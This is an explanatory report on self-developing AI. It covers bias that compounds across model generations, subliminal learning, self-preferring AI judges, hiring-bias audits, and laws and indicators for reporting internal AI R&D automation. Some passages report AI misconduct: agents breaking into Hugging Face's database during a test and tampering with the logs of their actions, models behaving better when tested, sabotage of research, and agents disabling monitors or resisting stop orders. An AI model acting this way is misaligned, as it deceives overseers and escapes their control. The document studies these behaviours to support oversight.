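Suppose a model generates profiles of people to train its successor, and one group makes up 40% of the profiles. A judge keeps 50% of that group's profiles and 60% of everyone else's. Of every 100 profiles, it keeps 20 from the group and 36 from the rest, so the group's share falls to 20 out of 56, or 35.7%.

The judge's selection has reduced the group's odds (its share divided by everyone else's) from 0.667 to 0.556, a factor of 1.2. If each successor reproduces the new mix and the same judge selects every time, the odds after *n* rounds are 0.667/1.2ⁿ.

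| Round | Group's share | Fall since the previous version | Fall since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 35.7% | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 2 | 31.6% | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| 3 | 27.8% | 3.8 points | 12.2 points |
| 4 | 24.3% | 3.5 points | 15.7 points |
| 5 | 21.1% | 3.2 points | 18.9 points |

A rule that blocks any fall of more than five points between versions would allow every round, although the group has lost almost half its share. The test gets easier to pass because each fall is smaller than the one before. The same limit measured from the original version would stop the process in round two.

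A fixed baseline also makes the loss easier to distinguish from chance. With 500 profiles from each version, a fall of four points could easily be due to chance, but a fall of 19 could not. Audits also need the comparison with the previous version, which shows which change caused the loss and catches sudden jumps.

The original version may have been unfair too, so staying close to it proves little about fairness. A system's users can also change for good reasons. Pu and colleagues recommend testing each version on a fixed reference population as well as on its current users, which separates a change in the system from a change in who uses it. If the team has to replace the baseline, someone outside the team should approve the change. Otherwise a series of reasonable updates would bring back the original problem.

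### Models trained on their own output

Social bias can grow even when no judge selects the outputs. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them, repeating this cycle for five rounds. In one version of the experiment, it completed biographies from their opening words, and in another, it was given three human-written examples and wrote whole biographies.

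The researchers tested each round on human biographies they had held back. The model had to choose between the person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, the researchers subtracted the model's success rate on women from its success rate on men. They combined the results into a single gap, where zero means equal treatment.

The gap was 13.2 after training on the human biographies. It rose to 19.4 after five rounds of training on the model's own completions of existing openings. The model already recognised female nurses more readily than male ones and male professors more readily than female ones, and training on its own output strengthened these stereotypes.

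With whole biographies, the gap reached 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored 24.6% on a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, about what guessing would achieve. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because the model had become bad at recognising anyone's profession.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness declines before the usual signs of damage appear. The first round supports this, because the gap grew by about three points while the exam score fell by less than two. They also note that the model became better at predicting its training text, but this is weak evidence that it was undamaged, because the model had written most of that text.

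The most worrying result for an auditor comes from a variant in which each round restarted from an earlier copy of the model, so only the data carried over. With whole biographies, the gap rose from 13.2 to 18.9 while the model's accuracy at naming professions improved slightly, from 80.1% to 81.8%. A team that checked only average accuracy would have accepted the change, and discarding the old weights would not have prevented the problem.

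The experiment used a tiny model and covered only gender and occupation. The gap was erratic, sometimes rising by more than four points or falling by more than three in a single round. The system was also only related to self-improving AI, because no step in the loop searched for better outputs.

The same is true of the three fairness studies in Pu and colleagues' October 2026 comparison:

- Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of users over 500 rounds, with users leaving when a model served them badly. Training for the best average result lowered both the minority's accuracy and its share of the users. Training that protected the worst-served group reduced the losses.
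- Wyllie and colleagues followed ten generations of models on a task of classifying gender from faces. Differences in accuracy grew between 14 groups defined by race and age.
- Wang and colleagues updated a language model three times on news with a left or right slant. Its political bias grew more with generated articles than with the same number of real ones.

Feedback can also reduce a bias. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), one way of generating text produced less toxic language than the training data contained, and toxicity fell as the model's output entered later training sets. Whether feedback increases or reduces a bias depends on how the model's output differs from its training data, so auditors have to measure the effect in each case.

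### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Removing everything about people from the generated data may not be enough to prevent all this. In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the model on these sequences, which contained no reference to the animal, and the copy often acquired the same preference. In one case, the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from 12% to about 60%.

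Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They also passed harmful behaviour from one model to another through numbers, even after filtering out those with bad associations, such as 666. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models. A successor is often still at risk, because it starts from the same base model as the system that wrote its data.

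Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that saves computing power by training only a small set of weights added to the model. If that is right, the risk may be lower for a company that retrains all of a model's weights. The explanation is hard to check on the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. Another team has found the effect in one of Google's open models.

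Most of these experiments involved one model teaching another once, so they do not show what happens over many rounds of self-improvement. They are still a good reason to test the successor itself as well as inspect its training data, and to record which model wrote that data.

### Judges that favour their own work

Evaluator bias seems especially relevant to self-developing AI when a model judges its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Each ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

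The size of the bias depends on the measure. One judge, a GPT model called Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competition, but it appeared to favor itself the least of any judge when the researchers used scores instead of ranks. The two measures can differ because a judge that gives everyone low scores can still rank itself first. Terra's answers also came second overall, so their quality partly justified the high ranking it gave them.

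A judge may also choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test, which also measures how often the judge chooses an equally poor answer from another model of similar ability. If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the extra five percentage points count as self-preference, and the rest is ordinary error.

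Using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models gave higher marks than people did to text the models could easily predict, whether or not the models had written it. Another model from the same company may find the same text easy to predict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like the judges.

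*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) studied a process closer to self-improvement, in which models revised and rated their own translations over ten rounds. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their work increasingly high scores, but comparison with reference translations showed no real improvement. The models made no lasting changes to themselves, so this too is a system related to self-developing AI rather than an example of it.

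Pu and colleagues' survey includes self-improving systems with the same weakness. In MASS, the newly trained model helps optimise and evaluate the next one, although its developers also used outside judgments over the two cycles they ran. Another example is the evaluator that passed almost everything once it had lost its fixed reference points. AIDE² avoided part of the problem by using fixed tests and hidden scores. This works well for code that a machine can check, but it is much harder to write a fixed test for good judgement.

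### How a bias audit works

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people. For the university team with the self-rewriting coding agent, an audit could go like this:

1. The auditors record which version they are testing and choose a realistic use, such as writing software that sorts job applications.
2. They name the groups and the harm, for instance women and men, and the rejection of qualified people.
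3. They collect several hundred applications and store them where the agent cannot read or edit them.
4. They choose a measure and a limit before they see any results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards.
5. They give the original, previous and new versions of the agent the same instructions. Each version writes the software several times, because an agent may write it differently on each attempt.
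6. They run all the software on the same applications, compare the groups, and estimate how much of any difference could be chance.
7. Someone with authority over the project blocks the new version, orders a repair, or accepts it and records the reason.

A common measure in hiring is the impact ratio. For a group *g*, it is

*impact ratio of g* = *selection rate of g* / *highest selection rate of any group*

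In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example with 100 men and 100 women. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. It is not the legal standard.

The judge that kept 50% of one group's profiles and 60% of the others' has an impact ratio of 0.83, so it would pass the four-fifths rule in every round. Over five rounds, however, the ratios multiply to 0.40. A limit designed for a single decision can therefore be far too loose when that decision is repeated.

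### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of this kind since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

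Few employers seem to have published anything. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that researchers checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or carry enough weight in the decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers also suspected that employers were withholding bad results, since a lawyer might reasonably advise that a missing audit is less risky than published evidence of discrimination.

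Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Some of the reassuring results meant very little because the auditors had tested the tool on made-up data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator.

Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. The example with 100 men and 100 women could also have had 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might fall below 0.8 under the worst assumption.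 Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

The audits are also a poor record of change. Some employers overwrote the old report by posting the new year's at the same web address. The researchers could find 2024 counterparts for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and without version numbers they often could not tell whether the tool had changed. An auditor of self-developing AI with records like these would have no baseline for comparing versions.

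The city did little to enforce the law at first. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and it testified that it took an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints. The State Comptroller later found a likely reason. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

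The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a more aggressive commissioner and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement may therefore improve, but the department's largest recent case, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, was about delivery workers' pay, not biased software.

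Even if the law were perfectly enforced, a company would not have to fix a biased tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and the city's guidance does not require employers to act on an audit's result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. In December 2025, however, New York State explicitly recognised discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, whatever the employer intended. This gives employers a stronger reason to repair their tools, but it may also make them less willing to publish evidence of bias.

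Connecticut's newer law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated tools but, unlike the city's, does not require a bias audit, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

This concerns ordinary hiring software, which changes far more slowly than an agent that rewrites itself. AIDE² accepted seven new versions in eight days, so an annual audit would have missed every intermediate version. A team can automate the comparison and run it before each change takes effect, but New York's experience suggests that someone outside the team should keep the old results and have the power to act on the new ones.

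### Who chooses the measure of fairness?

A system can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A perfect tool would select exactly those people. It would meet the ideal behind the measure that Proskurina and colleagues used, which is that everyone qualified gets through. But the women's impact ratio would be 40/60, or 0.67, so the tool would fail the four-fifths rule.

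The conflict is not a matter of poor engineering. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the chance that the tool selects a qualified person, and *f* the chance that it selects an unqualified one. The group's selection rate is then

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose that *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, so that qualified people have the same chance of being selected whichever group they belong to, and so do unqualified people. If *p* differs between the groups, their selection rates can be equal only when *t* equals *f*. The tool would then be just as likely to select an unqualified person as a qualified one, which is no better than choosing at random.

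The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled higher risk. The program's developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Researchers then showed that a tool cannot meet both standards when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, unless its predictions are perfect.

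More data would not settle such arguments, because people disagree about what a difference means. One public comment on New York City's draft rules objected that the impact ratio treats any difference in scores between groups as bias. That is a fair criticism if the groups differ in their qualifications for the job. Supporters of the ratio can answer that it does not depend on the employer's idea of "qualified", which may itself come from years of biased hiring. Another study in Pu and colleagues' survey found that equal treatment today may fail to help a group later, so even people who agree on the aim may choose different measures.

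New York City chose the impact ratio after hearing from employers, auditors and civil society groups. Employers still decide what to do with the result. In a self-developing system, the engineer who writes the acceptance test is likely to make the decision, perhaps without realising that it is an ethical choice. The people the software will assess have a better claim to a say in it, although somebody still has to settle their disagreements.

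Whoever chooses the fairness measure and the groups should write down both, with the reasons, and keep the system from changing them. A system that could edit its own fairness test might improve its score by switching measures instead of treating people better. Pu and colleagues accept that human goals and priorities between groups may change, but want people with the proper authority to approve the changes.

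### Groups and harms outside the audit

A bias audit can find a large disparity between named groups if it measures the right outcome and has enough cases, but it reveals little about anyone else. New York's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability, age or pregnancy. They may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so many gave no ratio for Native Hawaiians or American Indians.

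Testing every combination of relevant groups soon leaves too few people in each one. Two sexes, seven racial groups, five age bands and disability status produce 140 combinations, so 500 applications would average fewer than four people per combination. Auditors can collect more data, combine groups, or interview people about problems the figures don't show, but they cannot test for every kind of unfairness before every change.

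Harms that come from the system's autonomy also need different tests. An agent could treat every group of applicants equally while copying their files to an outside server, disabling its monitor or resisting an order to stop. A comparison of selection rates would not have detected OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face's database.

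## What developers report about AI that helps build AI

Outsiders know about the Hugging Face break-in because the two companies involved described it. They know much less about how AI routinely helps to build its successor, and nearly all of what they know comes from the developers' own documents.

### The main kinds of report

A system card accompanies a new model and describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and which safeguards it has. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out the rules in advance. A risk report weighs the dangers of a developer's models against its safeguards, and can cover models that only staff use. The newest kind of report gives figures on how much of a developer's research is done by AI. OpenAI published its first in September 2026, and Anthropic began a series the same month.

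Frameworks are useful mainly because outsiders can hold a company to them, or at least notice when it changes them. But publishing safety commitments has not stopped companies from weakening them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the leading companies and gave none of them more than a C+. Its evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

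### One risk estimate taken apart

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, it estimated how much the model could speed up overall AI progress. The company's scaling policy had set a threshold at a doubling, meaning two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. Anthropic concluded that it was well short of this threshold. Doubling progress by making staff more productive would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe".

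The evidence covers how much more productive staff had become and how productivity translates into progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions both. If staff had become about four times as productive, Anthropic's estimate implies that they would have to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. The post's own guess is that five times would be enough, if "productive" means everyone doing the same work that much faster. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model seems to imply about eight times.

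These guesses give the same fourfold figure very different meanings. Suppose that the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour, *L*:

*pace* = *L*ᵃ

If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold speed-up, *a* is about 0.19 and a fourfold speed-up increases the pace by 30%. The increase is 59% if doubling takes an eightfold speed-up, and 82% if it takes a fivefold one. The formula is only a rough approximation, but it shows that the reassuring conclusion depends heavily on the conversion, which readers can't check from Anthropic's one-sentence estimate.

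The fourfold figure is also doubtful. Such figures usually come from asking people how much faster they work, which people judge poorly. In a 2025 trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. There is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed since then, though the tools have improved enormously. Redwood's author thinks better measurements would be hard but feasible.

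### Why release is the wrong time to report

A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, but by then staff may have used the model for months to help build its successor. A model the developer never releases may not get a card.

A system card also describes a model, but self-developing AI can change a great deal while its model stays the same. The AIDE² research agent's seven accepted rewrites would not have required any changes to a card for its underlying model.

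The test scores in a card also leave open the main question, which is how much models are speeding up AI development. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks show a lot about what models can do, but that measuring this speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both address internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call them the most explicit attempts among the frameworks they analysed, and find their provisions on the subject nearly identical. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, has four duties that concern internal use:

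- Its published safety framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- It must review those assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
- Its incident reports must note whether internal use was involved.
- It must send the regulator confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use every quarter.

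California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The AIDE² run took eight days, so a developer that discovered an incident during a similar run could report it a week after the run ended and still meet California's usual deadline.

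The definitions limit these duties more than the deadlines do. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

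The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case under these rules, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it in California. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were taking a test, although it was a test of hacking and not of deception. But Chan and colleagues note that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. A law meant to cover internal use should probably make clearer whether developers must report an accident like this one, the best known from such use.

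SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not apply to the university team with the self-rewriting coding agent, because the team is only rewriting the software around someone else's model.

#### Europe's open question

European law is less settled. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper see several ways it could, such as when a company puts a system to use inside the EU, but nobody has tested the boundaries. A strong counterargument is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market, and much of the work in question fits that description.

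Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, ranging from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some less urgent harms. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company. According to Kwon and Casper, the code leaves signatories considerable discretion over how to carry out their duties, even for models that the Act clearly covers.

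In September 2026, Chan and colleagues argued that existing reporting duties either cover internal research inadequately or do not specify which indicators to report. The first criticism applies more to the EU than to California and New York, whose laws repeatedly mention internal use, but the second applies to all three. The EU requires some developers to disclose how much computing power they used for training, but none of these rules requires developers to report what share of the research AI did, how often people had to intervene, or how much faster the work went. A developer whose AI agents had doubled the pace of its research could comply with California's SB 53 without disclosing that to anyone.

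California's quarterly summaries would be a good place for such indicators because they already exist and are confidential. The regulator would still need to know which figures to ask for.

### Fourteen possible indicators

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 indicators in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The last column of the table gives their view of how sensitive each would be for a company to share.

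| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Whether AI could do the work | Tests are tidier than real research, and answers may leak into training data | Low |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Much depends on which people and tasks the testers choose | Low to moderate |
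| Planted sabotage | How much misconduct the company's oversight would catch | An AI told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Whether AI needs closer oversight | Models may behave better when they recognise a test | Low to moderate |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | AI's contribution is hard to separate from other causes | Low to moderate |
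| Staff surveys | Where AI saves time, and whether safety teams benefit as much as others | People misjudge their own speed | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How far people rely on AI in choosing training runs and releases | Staff may play down AI's role | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to checking it | Hours do not measure attention, and priorities change for other reasons | Low to moderate |
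| Defects in AI-produced work | Whether human review catches mistakes | Nobody counts the defects that nobody finds | Moderate to high |
| AI's attempts to subvert research | How often misconduct happens in real work | Well-hidden attempts never enter the count | Moderate to high |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people are doing and overseeing the work | Hiring also follows funding, and partial automation can make people more valuable | Moderate to high |
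| Division of computing between activities | Whether internal agents are growing faster than customer use | Cheaper software or a change in demand can shift the balance | High |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Chip prices and large training runs also raise it | Moderate |
| What AI may do without approval | How much depends on AI's judgement | Managers may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them | Moderate to high |

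The indicators companies can share most comfortably are mostly tests and surveys. Indicators of what happens inside the company, such as who makes decisions and how often AI tries to subvert the research, are more sensitive. If reporting is purely voluntary, companies will therefore tend to publish little besides benchmark scores.

Several indicators can move without any change in automation. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $4 billion on computing, so computing is 80% of the total. If chip prices rise by half, the same computing costs $6 billion and its share rises to 86%. Chan and colleagues therefore want people to read the indicators together. If AI takes a larger part in important decisions while defects in its work increase, that is more worrying than either change alone.

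Most of the indicators also describe automation that has already happened, and a small increase late in the process can speed up research more than a large one early on. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Automating the first 26% of the work makes research about 1.35 times as fast, while going from 90% to 95% doubles the pace, from 10 to 20 times the original speed. The real gains would be smaller, because agents take time and experiments need computing power. Even so, a regulator who waited for a big jump in the automated share could easily miss the most important period.

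### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

#### Anthropic's automation scale

Anthropic rates how automated its research work is on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research group. At level 0, AI does none of the work. At level 3, it does large portions under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at level 5 no person is involved. Epoch AI has also divided AI research into more than 60 tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one.

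Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work was at level 5. Anthropic also reported that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July, though some safety research relies more on people than on computing.

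Anthropic based the 26% figure on internal records, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack. Unlike a benchmark, these records cover real work, but they may overrepresent tasks that people discuss. Anthropic also acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A generous judge could rate much of the level 3 work as level 4, since the two levels differ mainly in how closely a person directs the task.

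#### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI estimates how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the share they finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

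Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The effect could be large. If researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring and writing that code, the average success rate would be 52%. If they moved to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to about 66%, even if the agents had not improved.

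OpenAI also publishes many measures of activity. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices it charges customers, and the heaviest users used nearly ten times as much. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that more activity does not by itself show faster scientific progress. For instance, OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had more computing power, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

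In OpenAI's November report, pretraining researchers attributed every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. These few interviews are only a start toward the systematic reporting that Sarma and colleagues found missing.

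The same report includes a survey relevant to OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which is based on a mid-career engineer's help. Of 28 researchers, 27 preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The poll was small and the choice hypothetical, but the question was close to whether the model has reached that threshold.

#### Why the two figures do not compare

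It would be natural to conclude from 46% and 26% that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic. The figures do not support this, because Anthropic's is a share of all the research work it measured, while OpenAI's is a share of the tasks that people chose to give to agents. If *d* is the share of tasks that researchers delegate and *s* the agents' success rate, then

*automated share* = *d* × *s*

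In a hypothetical example, two companies each have 100 equal tasks. Researchers at the first delegate only 30 easy tasks to agents, which complete 26, for a success rate of 87% and an automated share of 26%. Researchers at the second delegate 80 tasks and agents complete 37, for a success rate of 46% and an automated share of 37%. The second company's agents are less impressive by OpenAI's measure, but the company has automated more of its research.

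The two companies also define success differently. Anthropic's level 4 requires AI to complete most of a task under supervision, whereas OpenAI's headline rate requires an agent to finish without help. The difference matters because, in OpenAI's figures for January to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The headline figures are also two months apart in a year when both were rising quickly.

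Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes any frontier developer could reproduce its index with its own data and have a third party validate it. That would help, especially if companies also published how many tasks they sampled, how many they delegated, and how many supposed successes people later had to redo. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's and Google's. Naam uses those two companies' figures to argue that AI can handle much shorter tasks in real research than influential forecasts suggest. Whether or not Naam is right, it is good that an outsider could make this argument from the companies' own records.

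### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures AI companies' openness more broadly, although it was not designed for this problem. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators and gives a point for each indicator that a company's disclosures satisfy. The indicators cover how a company makes its flagship model, the model itself, and how the model is distributed and used. The researchers asked companies to report on their practices, collected information themselves for six that did not provide the basis for their own scores, and gave companies a chance to clarify.

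The average score was 40.69 out of 100, up from 37 in 2023 but down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta finished in the middle. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in October, still treated this edition as the latest and urged caution about the fall because the criteria had changed.

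That caution is justified because the 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use their models and how companies monitor those models. It also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, none of which scored well. The researchers had to gather the information for Anthropic and five other companies, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

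Newcomers don't fully explain the decline. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI appeared in both years, and their scores fell by an average of 15.5 points. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. The new indicators may account for some of this, but companies also stopped disclosing some information. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

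Even a company with a perfect score would disclose little about self-developing AI, because most of the indicators concern a flagship model and its effects on the outside world. The companies that score best mainly sell to businesses, which presumably want to know what they are buying. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. Customers are even less likely to reward a company for disclosing how many of its experiments were designed by AI.

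### The costs of disclosure

The companies' most obvious objection is that a good report helps their rivals. If a developer reveals which parts of research its AI agents do well and how much computing power it gives them, competitors can copy its approach. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. This is a problem for anyone who wants both openness and a slower race, because the details that best show how fast a company is moving may also help others catch up.

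A mandatory rule would make the burden more equal, since each company would see its rivals' figures as well as publishing its own. OpenAI wants the law to require AI labs to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators, which would go beyond California and New York law. Equal disclosure would still help a follower more than a leader, and it wouldn't cover developers in countries without the rule.

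Security is a better reason for secrecy in some cases. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. An attacker could use a public list of what each agent may do without approval to choose which one to target. A general statement that no agent may change production code unsupervised reveals much less and is still useful to the public.

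Companies may also have a reason not to look for problems. Suppose AI tries to subvert research 100 times at each of two companies, and one detects 60 of the attempts while the other detects ten. If both report every attempt they detect, the more careful company looks six times as dangerous. Legal deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident have a similar weakness, because they never start for incidents the company doesn't discover.

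Companies can partly correct for undetected incidents by having testers plant sabotage attempts and measuring how many are caught. If a company catches 60% of planted attempts, 60 reported incidents suggest about 100 real ones. If it catches only 10%, ten reported incidents suggest the same total. This correction works only if planted attempts are about as hard to detect as real ones, and a model trying to hide its sabotage would probably be harder to catch. Still, regulators should ask for the detection rate along with the incident count, and should treat a lack of monitoring as a problem in itself.

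Developers' automation figures can be too low or too high. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation to avoid government intervention. A company that sells coding agents also has an obvious reason to exaggerate how much they do, and surveys of its own enthusiastic staff would make this easy. Outside checks are therefore necessary even when nobody suspects a company of hiding anything.

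#### Different readers, different details

A company could report different information to different audiences. The public could receive broad figures, such as the automated share of research and the number of serious incidents. A government agency could receive sensitive figures in confidence, and auditors could examine the records behind both. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments on AI's role in important decisions, AI's attempts to subvert research, how computing power is divided, and the share of spending that goes to computing. Their later paper would add data for estimating whether an intelligence explosion is likely, and details of how companies decide to expand their internal use of a research system. Chan and colleagues think developers at the frontier of automated research should have the strongest duties.

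Governments could also publish averages for the whole industry, but these conceal each company's figure only if enough companies take part. If only two do, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own, while with five, each can work out only the combined total of the other four. Since very few companies are at the frontier, an average might have to include some that are well behind it, which would make it less informative about the leaders.

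Confidential reports require the public to trust officials to understand the figures and act on them. An agency without technical staff might file the reports without acting. A government could also use them to favour one company, and Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow down that company's competitors. Some public disclosure is therefore worth the competitive disadvantage it creates, partly because it lets people ask why an agency has not acted.

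### Have reports changed any decisions?

Reporting has most clearly affected how much companies disclose. After the first Transparency Index, the companies that took part in 2024 disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal processes for disclosure. European and American lawmakers also drew on the index. But most of the returning companies' scores fell the following year, so the pressure of a ranking may not last.

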